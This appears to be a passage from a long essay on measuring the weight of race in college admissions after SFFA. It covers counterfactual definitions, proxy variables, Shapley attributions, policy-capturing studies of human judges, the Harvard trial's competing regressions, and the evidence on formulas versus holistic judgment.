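The federal government is also withdrawing older guidance. Modan (2026), in *Trump administration*, reports that in October 2026 the Justice and Education Departments declared seven civil rights documents unenforceable and put them under review. One of them advised colleges on race-conscious admissions, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026). Knott (2026), in *ED Rescinds ‘Outdated’ Guidance Docs*, counts 118 guidance documents that the Education Department rescinded on December 3. These actions do not change the essay passage, which only the Supreme Court can revise.

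The administration's position has the most practical effect through investigations. In August 2026, the Justice Department accused Duke University's law school of using personal essays and first-generation status (having parents who did not attend college) as stand-ins for race. It found that black and Hispanic applicants were much more likely to get in than white and Asian applicants with the same academic credentials, according to the Associated Press's *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026). The department had reached similar findings about the medical schools at Yale and the University of California, Los Angeles, and had opened investigations into 15 others. The College Fix's *Justice Department to review Duke medical school* (2026) reports that in October the department received a case alleging that Duke's medical school had used "race-revealing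 proxies".

These are a government agency's accusations, not court rulings, although the department calls them findings. The Duke law school figures are consistent with either a hidden preference or lawful credit for qualities that grades and test scores miss. To rule out the lawful explanation, the department would have to show that readers valued those qualities differently by race. Still, colleges have strong reasons to settle. A Title VI violation can put a whole university's federal funding at risk, and the Justice Department has begun investigating funding recipients under the False Claims Act, a fraud statute, as Sidley's *U.S. DOJ Issues Guidance on “Unlawful Discrimination” Related to DEI Programs* explains.

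### When lawful decisions train an unlawful model

When the law changes, a dean can immediately instruct human readers to stop considering race, but a model trained to imitate their past decisions keeps whatever it learned from the old files. Suppose that in 2019 a college's readers admitted 30% of black applicants with a certain record and 20% of white applicants with the same record, and that the whole gap came from the individualized "plus" that *Grutter* allowed. If the files include race, an accurate model will give those two groups scores of about 0.30 and 0.20. A college that ranked applicants by those scores in 2026 would be giving race a weight of ten percentage points, and it could not defend the practice by pointing out that the readers' decisions were legal in 2019.

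If the college removes the race entry, the model may recover part of the gap from club memberships or essays. The college's criteria would then be neutral on their face, and a court would probably ask about purpose, as in the magnet-school cases. Training software has no purpose in the legal sense, so the court would examine what the officials who chose the model wanted from it.

The essay passage creates a further difficulty because it makes legality depend on the reason for a decision. In 2019 a reader could lawfully credit the applicant who wrote the complaints-procedure essay for both her persistence and her race. The training data record only that she was "admitted", so a model cannot learn from that label which part of the credit is still permitted. Training only on decisions made since the ruling would solve the problem if readers have stopped rewarding race, which the Justice Department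 disputes at Duke.

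## What is an attribute's weight when nobody wrote one down?

An imitation model trained on a college's 2019 decisions may still favor applicants of one race, but the size of that preference isn't written anywhere in the model. To measure it, an auditor needs a definition of attribute weight that works for any way of scoring applicants, written or unwritten. The standard definition compares two scores for the same file.

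Write the score as *f*(*x*, *r*). Here *r* is the protected attribute, which is 1 for members of a particular group and 0 for everyone else. The letter *x* stands for the rest of the file, such as grades, essays and activities, and *f* is whatever procedure turns a file into a score. The individual effect of *r* is then

*f*(*x*, 1) − *f*(*x*, 0)

or the score of the file with group membership minus the score of the same file without it. The average effect is the mean of these differences over a stated group of applicants. Their standard deviation measures the spread, meaning how much the effect differs from one applicant to the next.

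The definition comes from research on cause and effect. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) describes the version that social scientists apply to human decisions and its main difficulty. Researchers can observe only one of the two decisions for each person, so they must estimate an average by comparing different people. An auditor with access to a model can compute both scores for every applicant.

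### Fixed amounts and interactions

Because *r* has only two values, anyone can rewrite a scoring procedure as

*f*(*x*, *r*) = *a*(*x*) + *r* × *b*(*x*)

where *a*(*x*) is the score without membership and *b*(*x*) is the individual effect. If *b*(*x*) is the same number for every file, *r* has only a main effect, which means that it adds a fixed amount. If *b*(*x*) changes with something else in the file, there is an interaction: the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another.

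An interaction can have a large effect without giving everyone in a group the same bonus. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) describes a hypothetical technology company that predicts job performance partly from the number of elective computer science courses an applicant took. Minority students took fewer, in part because they felt alienated in the curriculum, and for them the number is much less predictive of later performance. With invented figures, a model might predict 50 points plus 5 per course for majority applicants and a flat 65 for minority applicants. Minority status would then be worth 15 points to someone who took no courses, nothing to someone who took three, and minus 10 to someone who took five.

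A single average curve can obscure effects that differ from person to person, so *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposes plotting a separate curve for each individual. In the extreme case, a model could give half of a group 10 extra points for race and take 10 points from the other half, and the average effect of race would be zero.

### Three systems compared

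Imagine a pool of 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom belong to the group, and three ways of scoring them.

System A adds 20 points for *r* = 1. System B adds 10 points, or 30 if the member's essay describes hardship, as half of the group's essays do. System C has no entry for *r*. Its developers trained it to reproduce System A's scores from the rest of the file, which includes an attribute *z*, such as membership in a certain club. 80% of the group has *z*, compared with 10% of other applicants. System A gives no points for *z*, and nothing else in the file is related to *r* or *z*.

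System C still rewards *z*. In the pool, 160 group members and 80 other applicants have it. Two-thirds of these 240 people received System A's bonus, so their average bonus was 13.3 points. Of the 760 people without *z*, only 40 are group members, and the average bonus was 1.1 points. A model that minimizes squared error will add these averages to the scores, which makes *z* worth about 12.3 points.

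Group members now receive 10.9 extra points on average and other applicants receive 2.3, so the group keeps about 8.6 points of its original 20-point advantage. But under System C, the 40 group members without *z* lose nearly all of their bonus, and 80 people outside the group gain 13.3 points each.

| System | Individual effect of *r* on a member's score | Average effect | Standard deviation | Group's average advantage from the bonus |
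|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 10 or 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 |

Systems A and B differ only in the spread. An auditor who fitted a formula without interactions to System B's scores would miss that difference and misstate the effect of hardship. If half of the other applicants' essays also describe hardship, the formula would give 20 points for membership and 4 for hardship, although hardship earns nothing for anyone outside the group.

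In System C, 43% of the bonus remains. That share equals the squared correlation between *r* and the best prediction of *r* from the rest of the file. Several weak proxies together can predict *r* better than any one of them, and if the file predicted *r* perfectly, all 20 points would remain. How well real applications predict *r* would have to be measured.

### Telling a proxy from an ordinary attribute

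Statisticians would describe the 12.3 points for *z* as omitted-variable bias, because they reflect the effect of a variable missing from the model. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults from changes of last name and the number of joint accounts. Both variables lose all their predictive power when marital status is added to the model, because they had mattered only as indicators of divorce. Likewise, if the developers of System C put *r* back and retrained the system, the points for *z* would fall from 12.3 to zero and *r* would get 20.

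Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, apply a version of this comparison to the prices quoted by 34 Illinois car insurers. They derive new formulas for its margin of error because a pricing algorithm always quotes the same customer the same price. The test flagged none of the insurers under the usual formula, but under the new ones it found a statistically significant shift at all 34, and at 16 the shift was also large enough to matter. An auditor of System C would find the shift only by running the test on the scores that System C was trained to copy. System C's own scores depend on *z* alone, so the test would find no shift in them, even with both *r* and *z* available.

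Proxies are also harder to identify when an attribute has some value of its own. If System A had given 5 points for the club, System C would give about 17.3, and we would need data on *r* to tell how much of that came from race. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, makes the general point that diagnosing racial bias in a model requires information about race.

Even with that information, the test can fail when attributes are correlated. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) notes that if two attributes are exact copies, one common kind of regression splits the credit equally between them, so either can appear to be a proxy for the other depending on which the auditor tries first. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that no formal property makes a variable a racial proxy and that calling it one is a political and moral choice. That goes too far for System C,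 where by construction *z* has no other use. The argument is more persuasive for membership in a real club, which may indicate both race and commitment.

### Matching the systems to the law

The three systems seem to match the Supreme Court's rulings, though each match needs a qualification. System A has the constant effect that the Court rejected in *Gratz*, System B has the varying effect that it accepted in *Grutter*, and System C has the zero effect that *SFFA* requires.

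An average effect of zero cannot satisfy SFFA, because a college could achieve that average by favoring some members of a group and penalizing others. The effect must be zero for each applicant. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which proposes a mathematical definition of fair prediction, also rejects a limit on the average as too weak. System C meets the stricter condition but still passes on part of a racial bonus. Its legality would depend on the college's purpose, which cannot be determined from the formula.

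Variation is not enough to satisfy *Grutter* either. If a college tossed a coin to decide whether each member got 10 points or 30, the effects would have the same average and spread as System B's, but nobody would have considered applicants individually. The variation has to depend on something relevant in the applicant's file. System B does this crudely, with two values fixed in advance, so it might have failed even in 2003. It is plainly unlawful now, because it rewards hardship only when a group member describes it. A college could instead give 20 points to every applicant who describes hardship and none for membership. The individual effect of *r* would then be zero, even if members described hardship more often.

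A rule can give weight to race without assigning it points. A college that admits group members at 80 points and everyone else at 100 adds no points for race, yet makes exactly the same decisions as one that uses System A with a single cutoff of 100. Ho and Xiang make this argument about lending algorithms that set a different credit-score cutoff for each group. They also reject the defense that race is only one of many inputs to a model. Michigan's index had many inputs too, and the number of inputs doesn't measure how much race affects the result.

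### Scores and outcomes

Suppose a college admits everyone with at least 100 points. System A's bonus adds 20 points to every group member's score, but it changes the outcome only for those with 80 to 99 other points. A member with 105 other points would get in without it, and one with 60 would be rejected even with it.

Even a fixed bonus "varies by applicant" when measured by outcomes. The law school dean testified that race decided some cases and not others, but this would have been equally true of the undergraduate index. The testimony supports the distinction between the two Michigan systems only if it describes how readers valued race, and not merely which applicants were borderline.

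Imitation models complicate this further because they usually produce a probability. Many of them add up the evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of admission to the chance of denial, and then convert the total to a probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 2% chance only to about 5% and a 95% chance to 98%. An attribute that always adds the same amount to the log-odds can therefore change the probability by different amounts for different applicants.

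An auditor can avoid choosing a scale by comparing group members who would tie if *r* were 0. Suppose two members each have 85 other points, but only one describes hardship. System A gives both 105. System B gives 115 to the one who describes hardship and 95 to the other, and the college admits only the first. That difference remains under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. The comparison also matches the complaint in *Gratz* about uniform treatment.

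A trained model will rarely pass or fail this test clearly. A neural network that copied System A from files including *r* might add 19.6 points for one member and 20.7 for another because it learned imperfectly. That difference is estimation error, which a college could not present as individual attention. The auditor would have to find out which features of the file the variation follows and whether an admissions reader could defend them.

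When places are limited, one applicant's race can also change another applicant's result. In one example, three applicants compete for two places: a group member with 85 points before any bonus, and two nonmembers with 95 and 90. With System A's bonus, the member and the nonmember with 95 get in, but without it the nonmember with 90 takes the member's place. A formula applied to one file at a time cannot show this effect. Removing the bonus for everyone also lowers the score needed to get in, so it is a different experiment from changing one applicant's *r*. The law school's expert in *Grutter* was considering a process that ignored race for every applicant.

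### What else changes when race changes?

The definition assumes that an auditor can change *r* and leave *x* alone. This computation is always possible, but it may not answer a rejected applicant's question. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) discuss the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." They argue that someone must decide what being Latina consists of, and which other facts about Nora would stay the same, before anyone can call the sentence true or false.

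Suppose that a model gives 108 points to the black applicant who wrote about racial slurs and her campaign for a complaints procedure. An auditor could construct at least three comparison files, with invented scores:

| Comparison file | Score | Apparent effect of race |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the race entry to "white" | 104 | 4 |
| Change the entry and delete the whole episode | 88 | 20 |
| Change the entry and replace the slurs with mockery of a disability, keeping the campaign | 107 | 1 |

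Changing only the race entry produces an essay in which a white student's classmates attack her for being black. The training files probably contained few such essays, so the model's score may mean little. Deleting the episode removes evidence of persistence, which a college may lawfully reward. Replacing the slurs comes closest to the distinction in SFFA but doesn't match it exactly. The right file for comparison therefore depends partly on what the law allows a college to credit.

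Older admissions data raise the same difficulty. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap largely vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the more competitive ones. The estimated effect of sex is therefore very different when department is held fixed than when it is allowed to vary. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to both calculations, because both treat sex as a trait that exists apart from its social consequences. They see the association of mathematics with men as part of what sex means in society. They compare isolating sex to asking what effects Catholicism would have if it had nothing to do with the pope or Mass.

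Researchers have tried to make the comparison more manageable. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the perception of a trait instead of the trait itself. An experimenter cannot change a job applicant's race but can change the name on a résumé. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can study separately. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) reply that perceiving someone's race often includes beliefs about other things, such as wealth or a criminal record, so a researcher who holds those beliefs fixed may be removing part of the perception under study.

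Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, concludes that no causal comparison can identify discrimination without a moral theory of fair treatment. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept much of the criticism but defend causal tests. They treat race as a summary of more detailed facts, much as "red" summarizes crimson and scarlet. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, yet it makes sense to ask whether a bird pecked at the object because it was red. To test the effect of race, a researcher must change the facts that make up the category and state which facts those are, so others can dispute the list.

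This reply helps an auditor because it replaces a hidden assumption with a written one. It also has some support in how courts reason. Mossé and colleagues point out that in a 2020 employment case, the Supreme Court described its causation test as directing judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

If changing the race entry in realistic files changes a model's scores, the model uses that entry, however the dispute over what race is gets resolved. If the scores stay the same, this simple flip is less informative, because the model may still be using a proxy, as System C does.

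### Dividing the credit among correlated attributes

Many auditors use software that splits a model's score among the entries in an applicant's file. A popular family of methods uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from the average score in the pool, reveals the applicant's entries one at a time, and records how much each entry changes the expected score. Averaging these changes over every possible order gives each entry's share.

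The method needs an assumption about the entries it has not revealed. An "interventional" version fills them in from the whole applicant pool, ignoring any correlation with the revealed entries. A "conditional" version fills them in from applicants who share the revealed entries. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two assumptions agree only when the attributes are independent.

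Applied to a group member who has *z*, they give these results:

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| System A: points credited to *r* | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| System A: points credited to *z* | 0 | 4.7 |
| System C: points credited to *r* | 0 | 3.4 |
| System C: points credited to *z* | 9.3 | 5.9 |

Conditional Shapley values give credit to *z* in System A, which doesn't use it, and to *r* in System C, which has no entry for it. Even the interventional value for System A is 16, not 20, because Shapley values measure the distance from the pool's average bonus, which is 4 points. They are therefore not the same as individual effects.

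In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from four facts about a person, leaving out body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, while the conditional version gave it some because it correlated with the facts in the model. Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version for explaining a bank's loan decisions, since an applicant needs to know what the model uses. But they note that the conditional version can help detect reliance on a sensitive attribute that the developers left out.

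Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) are more critical in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The conditional result depends on which attributes the auditor lists. If the audit of System C omits *r*, *z* receives the full 9.3 points, so two audits of the same model can produce different findings about race. The interventional version avoids this problem but tests the model on combinations of attributes that may never occur in real files. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on realistic files but not on the artificial ones, so the software failed to detect the discrimination.

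In an admissions dispute, the interventional version better shows whether a model uses a race entry, if the artificial files are plausible. The conditional version can suggest where to look for proxies, but it cannot establish a violation of SFFA, because it would attribute part of the score to race even in a system that rewarded only grades, if average grades differed by race.

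## Do human reviewers follow weights they never wrote down?

An auditor can alter a file and rerun a trained model, but a researcher who studies human reviewers usually has only the decisions they made. By 1960 psychologists had a method, called policy capturing, for estimating attribute weights from such decisions. The researcher fits a statistical formula to a person's decisions and treats the numbers in the formula as estimates of that person's weights.

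### Fitting a formula to a judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes the usual procedure. The researcher expresses each case as a list of numbers, which psychologists call cues. For a college applicant these might be grades, a test score and an interview rating. The judge rates many cases, and a computer then finds the weights *w* that bring the sum

rating = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × grades + *w*₂ × test score + *w*₃ × interview

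as close as possible to the judge's actual ratings. This is ordinary linear regression, with the judge's opinion as the thing to predict. Finally, the researcher checks how well the sum tracks the ratings, preferably on cases that played no part in the fitting. The usual measure is a correlation, which is 1 if the sum and the ratings rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

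In an early demonstration, *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960), two judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine numerical facts about each person, twice, several days apart. For each judge, Hoffman found the best-fitting weighted sum of the nine facts. It correlated 0.948 with Judge 15's ratings and 0.829 with Judge 18's. After a correction for each judge's inconsistency between the two occasions, the sum accounted for essentially everything systematic in Judge 15's ratings but left about 18% of the variation in Judge 18's unexplained.

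Hoffman didn't conclude that Judge 15 was adding up numbers mentally. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical formula but different structures, as calcite and aragonite do. Similarly, a formula can reproduce a judge's ratings without describing the mental process that produced them. Different formulas can even give identical predictions, since √(*X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*) equals *X* + *Y* for positive numbers.

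Regression weights can also mislead. In one of Hoffman's examples, adapted here to admissions, a reader's ratings correlate 0.40 with grades and 0 with family income, while grades and income correlate 0.71 with each other. Regression gives standardized weights of 0.80 for grades and −0.57 for income. Income would get that negative weight even if the reader had never seen it. Hoffman therefore proposed multiplying each weight by that factor's correlation with the ratings, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Grades then get a weight of 1 and income gets 0.

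But a reader who deliberately expected better grades from richer applicants could produce the same correlations, and for that reader zero would be the wrong answer. To tell the two readers apart, a researcher has to know what they saw. Hoffman could know this because he restricted his method to experiments in which the judge received only a fixed list of numbers, but a college file also contains essays and letters.

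### Clinicians and an admissions committee

Goldberg applied the method to a task that experts considered unusually complicated. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had looked at the 11-score personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most likely to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The sums fitted to the clinicians correlated about 0.77 with their ratings on average, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation. Professional lore implied a much worse fit, because it held that only the pattern of the scores mattered. The remaining variation was a mixture of inconsistency and whatever the clinicians did that a sum could not represent.

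When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, a weighted sum fitted the average better than it had fitted the typical individual, with a correlation of 0.89. Averaging cancels lapses of attention and some personal quirks, so a group's combined ratings may follow a formula more closely than any one member's do. This may not apply to an admissions committee, because its members argue before they vote, whereas the clinicians worked separately.

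The fitted formulas also correlated slightly better with the patients' actual diagnoses than the clinicians' judgments did, averaging 0.31 against 0.28. Goldberg's explanation was that fatigue and distraction don't affect a formula. The weights were stable enough that formulas fitted to only 123 profiles still outperformed the clinicians they were modeled on in 79% of comparisons on the remaining 738.

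Fitted weights can reveal a tendency that nobody stated. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, used the same data to compare the clinicians' weights with the weights that best predicted the diagnoses, and found that the clinicians had given too much weight to signs of pathology.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes applied the method to admissions in 1971, using the committee that chose graduate students for his own department at the University of Oregon. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) summarizes the results. Dawes modelled the committee's average rating of each applicant from the applicant's Graduate Record Examination score, undergraduate grades, and a rough rating of the applicant's college. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that faculty members gave the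 students after two to five years in the program, while the model's had a correlation of 0.25.

Rorer reports in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures* that Dawes also found a score on the fitted formula below which the committee had never admitted anyone. The committee had in effect been applying a cutoff it could have stated in advance. Dawes suggested rejecting applicants below it without discussion, and estimated that this would save graduate schools nationwide $18 million a year in staff time.

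Dawes first thought such a model did better because it extracted the sound principles behind the committee's ratings and discarded the lapses. He withdrew this explanation a year later, after models with random weights, each in a sensible direction, averaged 0.39 on the same task. The model's success was therefore weak evidence that it had recovered the committee's priorities.

### Complicated judges and simple sums

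Judges often say that how much one factor counts depends on the others. In one of the clearest early tests, five counselling psychologists judged people's sociability from eight personality scores and explained at length how they did it. Psychologist D said that two of the scores acted as a pair and should "add or detract nothing" unless both were very high or very low.

Hoffman reported a formula that followed D's description by multiplying paired scores and giving extra emphasis to extreme values. It correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain sum of the scores correlated 0.91. Hoffman suspected that people enjoy believing their thinking is more complicated than it is, though he admitted that his sample was one person.

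Later researchers tried formulas with products, powers, logarithms and branching rules. Rorer reviewed ten years of this work and concluded that, with few exceptions, the simple sum predicted judges' decisions about as well as anything else. This might mean that people just add, or that the method cannot detect anything more complicated. Rorer designed a test to find out.

He programmed a computer to apply 11 known decision rules to imaginary medical school applicants with a test score, a grade average and an interview rating, each from 0 to 3. Five of the rules imitated procedures that members of an admissions committee said they used. He then fitted a weighted sum to each set of decisions, as if they had come from a person whose method he didn't know. The table gives six of the results for decisions made without error.

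| How the computer rated an applicant | Correlation with the best-fitting sum |
|---|---|
| Added the three scores, with different weights | 1.00 |
| Counted how many scores were high (2 or 3) | 0.89 |
| Multiplied test score by grades | 0.88 |
| Took the first score that was clearly high or low | 0.82 |
| Used only the lowest of the three scores | 0.75 |
| Let the test score determine whether grades or the interview counted | 0.71 |

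The multiplication rule is purely an interaction, yet the best-fitting sum, 1.5 × test score + 1.5 × grades − 2.25, still has a correlation of 0.88 with it. That sum gives 2.25 points both to an applicant with scores of 3 and 0 and to one with scores of 1 and 2. The actual rule gives the first applicant 0 points and the second 2.

Rules like these give similar results for applicants who are strong or weak in everything, which raises the correlation, but different results for applicants with uneven records. An applicant with two excellent scores and one terrible one would fail under the lowest-score rule and do well under the counting rule. Individualized consideration should matter most for uneven records, so a high correlation over the whole pool is weak evidence about whether reviewers exercised it.

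As Dawes explains, sums fit so widely mainly because, in most selection tasks, a better score on one cue never hurts an applicant, whatever the other scores are, and a sum approximates almost any rule with that property. The sum still approximates the rule when the ratings contain random error, because the error shrinks all the estimated weights in proportion. When Rorer added enough error to make the computer's decisions quite unreliable, the sum fitted to the multiplication rule still correlated 0.88 with the true rule.

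A weighted sum fails when one cue reverses the meaning of another, for example if a college preferred high grades from applicants in rich neighborhoods and low grades from applicants in poor ones. Rorer's colleagues had looked for realistic cases for more than ten years, and their only good examples came from the stock market, where heavy trading is supposedly a good sign when prices are rising and a bad one when they are falling.

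A model that predicts decisions well may still have inaccurate weights. In an example from Dawes, the correct weights on four unrelated cues are 2, 1, −2 and −1, but someone uses 1, 2, −1 and −2. Every weight is wrong by a factor of two, yet the two sets of scores correlate at 0.80. Reproducing most of a committee's decisions is therefore much easier than establishing how much the committee cared about each attribute.

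### Do judges know their own weights?

Hoffman asked his judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, and compared their answers with the weights he had fitted. Judge 18's answers agreed closely with the fitted weights. Judge 15's differed noticeably, especially for three of the nine cues, even though a weighted sum of the cues had described this judge's ratings almost perfectly. Evidently, a judge who uses weights consistently may still be unable to report them.

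Psychologist D's stated weights were also fairly inaccurate, and he overrated both interactions he had described. The fitted weights would have reproduced his ratings better than his own account would have. Rorer found the same pattern in most of the research he reviewed, and concluded that people "often have poor insight into what they are doing".

This evidence is suggestive, but Hoffman published no margins of error for D's weights. Quite different weights can fit almost equally well, so some of the gap between what judges say and what researchers estimate may come from the estimates. The formula also predicted decisions better than the judge's own account of them did, and this finding is more reliable because it doesn't depend on knowing the true weights.

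### Two economists and 150,000 applicants

Harvard's admissions officers assigned no fixed weights to their ratings, but the ratings clearly did not count equally. Excluding recruited athletes and a few other favored groups, 39% of admitted students had an athletic rating of 4 or lower, the weak end of the scale. Fewer than 1% had an academic, extracurricular or personal rating that low, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts.

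The question at the 2018 trial was whether Asian American identity had a negative weight. Outside the favored groups, Asian American and white applicants were admitted at similar rates, but Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), which had sued Harvard, argued that the Asian American applicants had stronger records and should have done better.

Harvard had to hand over data on more than 150,000 domestic applicants to six entering classes, with hundreds of variables for each applicant. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University analyzed the data for SFFA, and David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, analyzed it for Harvard. Both used logistic regression, a form of policy capturing for yes-or-no decisions that adds weighted attributes to estimate the log-odds of admission. Both controlled for factors such as grades, test scores, intended major, parents' education, type of high school and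 economic disadvantage, but they differed on other choices.

| | Arcidiacono, for SFFA | Card, for Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes and other favored groups | Left out | Included |
| The six admissions years | Combined | Modelled separately |
| Personal rating | Left out | Included |
| Interactions | Some | None |
| Estimated effect of being Asian American rather than white | Negative and statistically significant | Very slightly negative, not significant |

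The favored groups were recruited athletes, children of alumni, children of faculty and staff, and applicants on a special interest list kept by the dean or director of admissions. They made up about 5% of applicants and 30% of those admitted. Arcidiacono left them out of his analysis because he considered them atypical, and acknowledged that Harvard had probably not discriminated against the Asian Americans among them. Card included them because they went through the same process as everyone else, and the trial court agreed with him.

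This choice affects the size of the estimate, because including people who suffered no penalty normally pulls an average effect toward zero. It also changes what the estimate measures. Card's figure describes Harvard's process as a whole, while Arcidiacono's is more relevant to an ordinary applicant with no special connection.

### Why the personal rating mattered

Excluding recruited athletes, Harvard's admissions officers gave a personal rating of 1 or 2, the best scores, to 22.6% of white applicants and 18% of Asian American applicants. Among applicants in the top tenth academically, excluding all the favored groups, the figures were 29.6% and 22.2%. Arcidiacono estimated that an average Asian American applicant outside the favored groups had a 17.8% chance of a strong personal rating, and would have had a 21.6% chance if race had no effect. Harvard offered no competing model of the rating.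 The trial court accepted that the negative relationship between Asian American identity and the personal rating was statistically significant under any reasonable set of controls.

The dispute was about what the relationship meant. Consider two hypothetical colleges that each admit students by adding an academic rating and a personal rating. At the first, readers take a point off the personal rating of every Asian American applicant. At the second, readers ignore race, but teachers write weaker letters about Asian American applicants, which lowers their personal ratings by a point on average. At both colleges, an economist who has the ratings but not the letters will find no effect of race on admission if the model includes the personal rating, and a one-point penalty for being Asian American if it doesn't.

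Card's model would therefore hide discrimination at the first college, and Arcidiacono's would wrongly indicate discrimination by readers at the second. The court recognized both dangers. A control affected by race absorbs part of race's effect, but leaving it out removes information about character and leadership that the rest of the data did not record.

The court thought Arcidiacono's estimate of the effect on the personal rating was probably too high, partly because his model didn't measure what applicants wrote in their essays. Teachers and counselors also seemed to describe Asian American applicants less favorably. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of white students and 37% of Asian American students had very strong recommendations. The court added that Harvard's officers were not responsible for bias in the letters they received.

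The court also relied on the officers' testimony that they had not used race in the personal rating and had seen no improper discrimination. It reasoned that because the whole committee took part in decisions, any effect must have been subtle enough for many diligent people to miss. Such a subtle effect is quite possible, since the estimated gap is about four strong ratings per hundred applicants. Nobody could notice that in a single file, and colleagues who share a slight tendency would have trouble noticing it in one another. The research on judges' insight is another reason to treat such testimony as evidence of what the officers intended more than of the weights they applied.

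In 2019 the court conceded that the gap in personal ratings had "not been fully and satisfactorily explained", but concluded that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian American applicants and had used race as a "non-mechanical plus factor". The Supreme Court found the program unlawful in 2023.

So economists can estimate average weights for a committee that never wrote any down, but in this case the estimated weight of race was either a significant penalty or close to zero, depending on which applicants they included and whether they trusted one rating. Whether the weight varied from person to person also depended on the model. In Arcidiacono's models of the ratings, the effect of being Asian American could be a bonus or a penalty, depending on the rating and on the applicant's sex and economic background. Card's admissions model contained no interactions, so within each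 year it gave every Asian American applicant the same coefficient.

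## Is holistic judgment more accurate than a formula?

A common defense of holistic review is that someone who considers the whole file will choose better students than a formula would. Psychologists have tested similar claims since the 1940s. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining the same facts. In clinical combination, a person thinks the facts over informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In mechanical combination, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction. The term "clinical" comes from studies of psychologists and their patients, but a college committee combines information the same way.

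Comparing a person's judgment with a formula is fair only if both have the same information. If the formula uses test scores that the person never saw, it may do better because of the scores and not because of how it combines them. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) therefore excluded studies in which the formula had information that the person lacked, with one possible exception. It did include studies in which the person had more information than the formula, and there were many of these.

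### The record since 1954

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate with a 1954 book that reviewed about twenty comparisons and found that formulas nearly always did at least as well as people. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that by 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which people did better, and that Goldberg soon disputed it.

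*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared formulas with human judgment in predicting human health and behavior. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while people were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The evidence shows that people seldom do better than formulas, although their judgment costs more. It doesn't show that people usually do much worse, because many of the comparisons were close to a tie.

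Kuncel and colleagues looked only at selection for jobs and education, and found 17 studies with 25 separate samples. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and what later happened.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Person or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
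| Grade average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For grades, the formulas accounted for about 34% of the variation and people's judgments for about 23%. A formula fitted to one set of students partly fits chance patterns in that set, so the researchers adjusted the formulas' correlations downward. Under the strictest adjustment, the formulas no longer predicted advancement or the other academic outcomes better than people did, but people did not predict any outcome better than the formulas.

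The near-tie in the last row depends on one study of 38 graduate students, in which professors' ratings correlated with later success at 0.74 and the formula's predictions at 0.54. The professors also had a measure of achievement that the formula did not use. Without that study, the human average in the row would fall to about 0.38, and the formulas' average would barely change.

This is weaker evidence about selective colleges than the table suggests. All nine academic samples come from studies published between 1943 and 1972. Most of the judges were counselors, interviewers or students. The only admissions committee was at Oregon, and Dawes could compare its ratings with later success for just 23 students.

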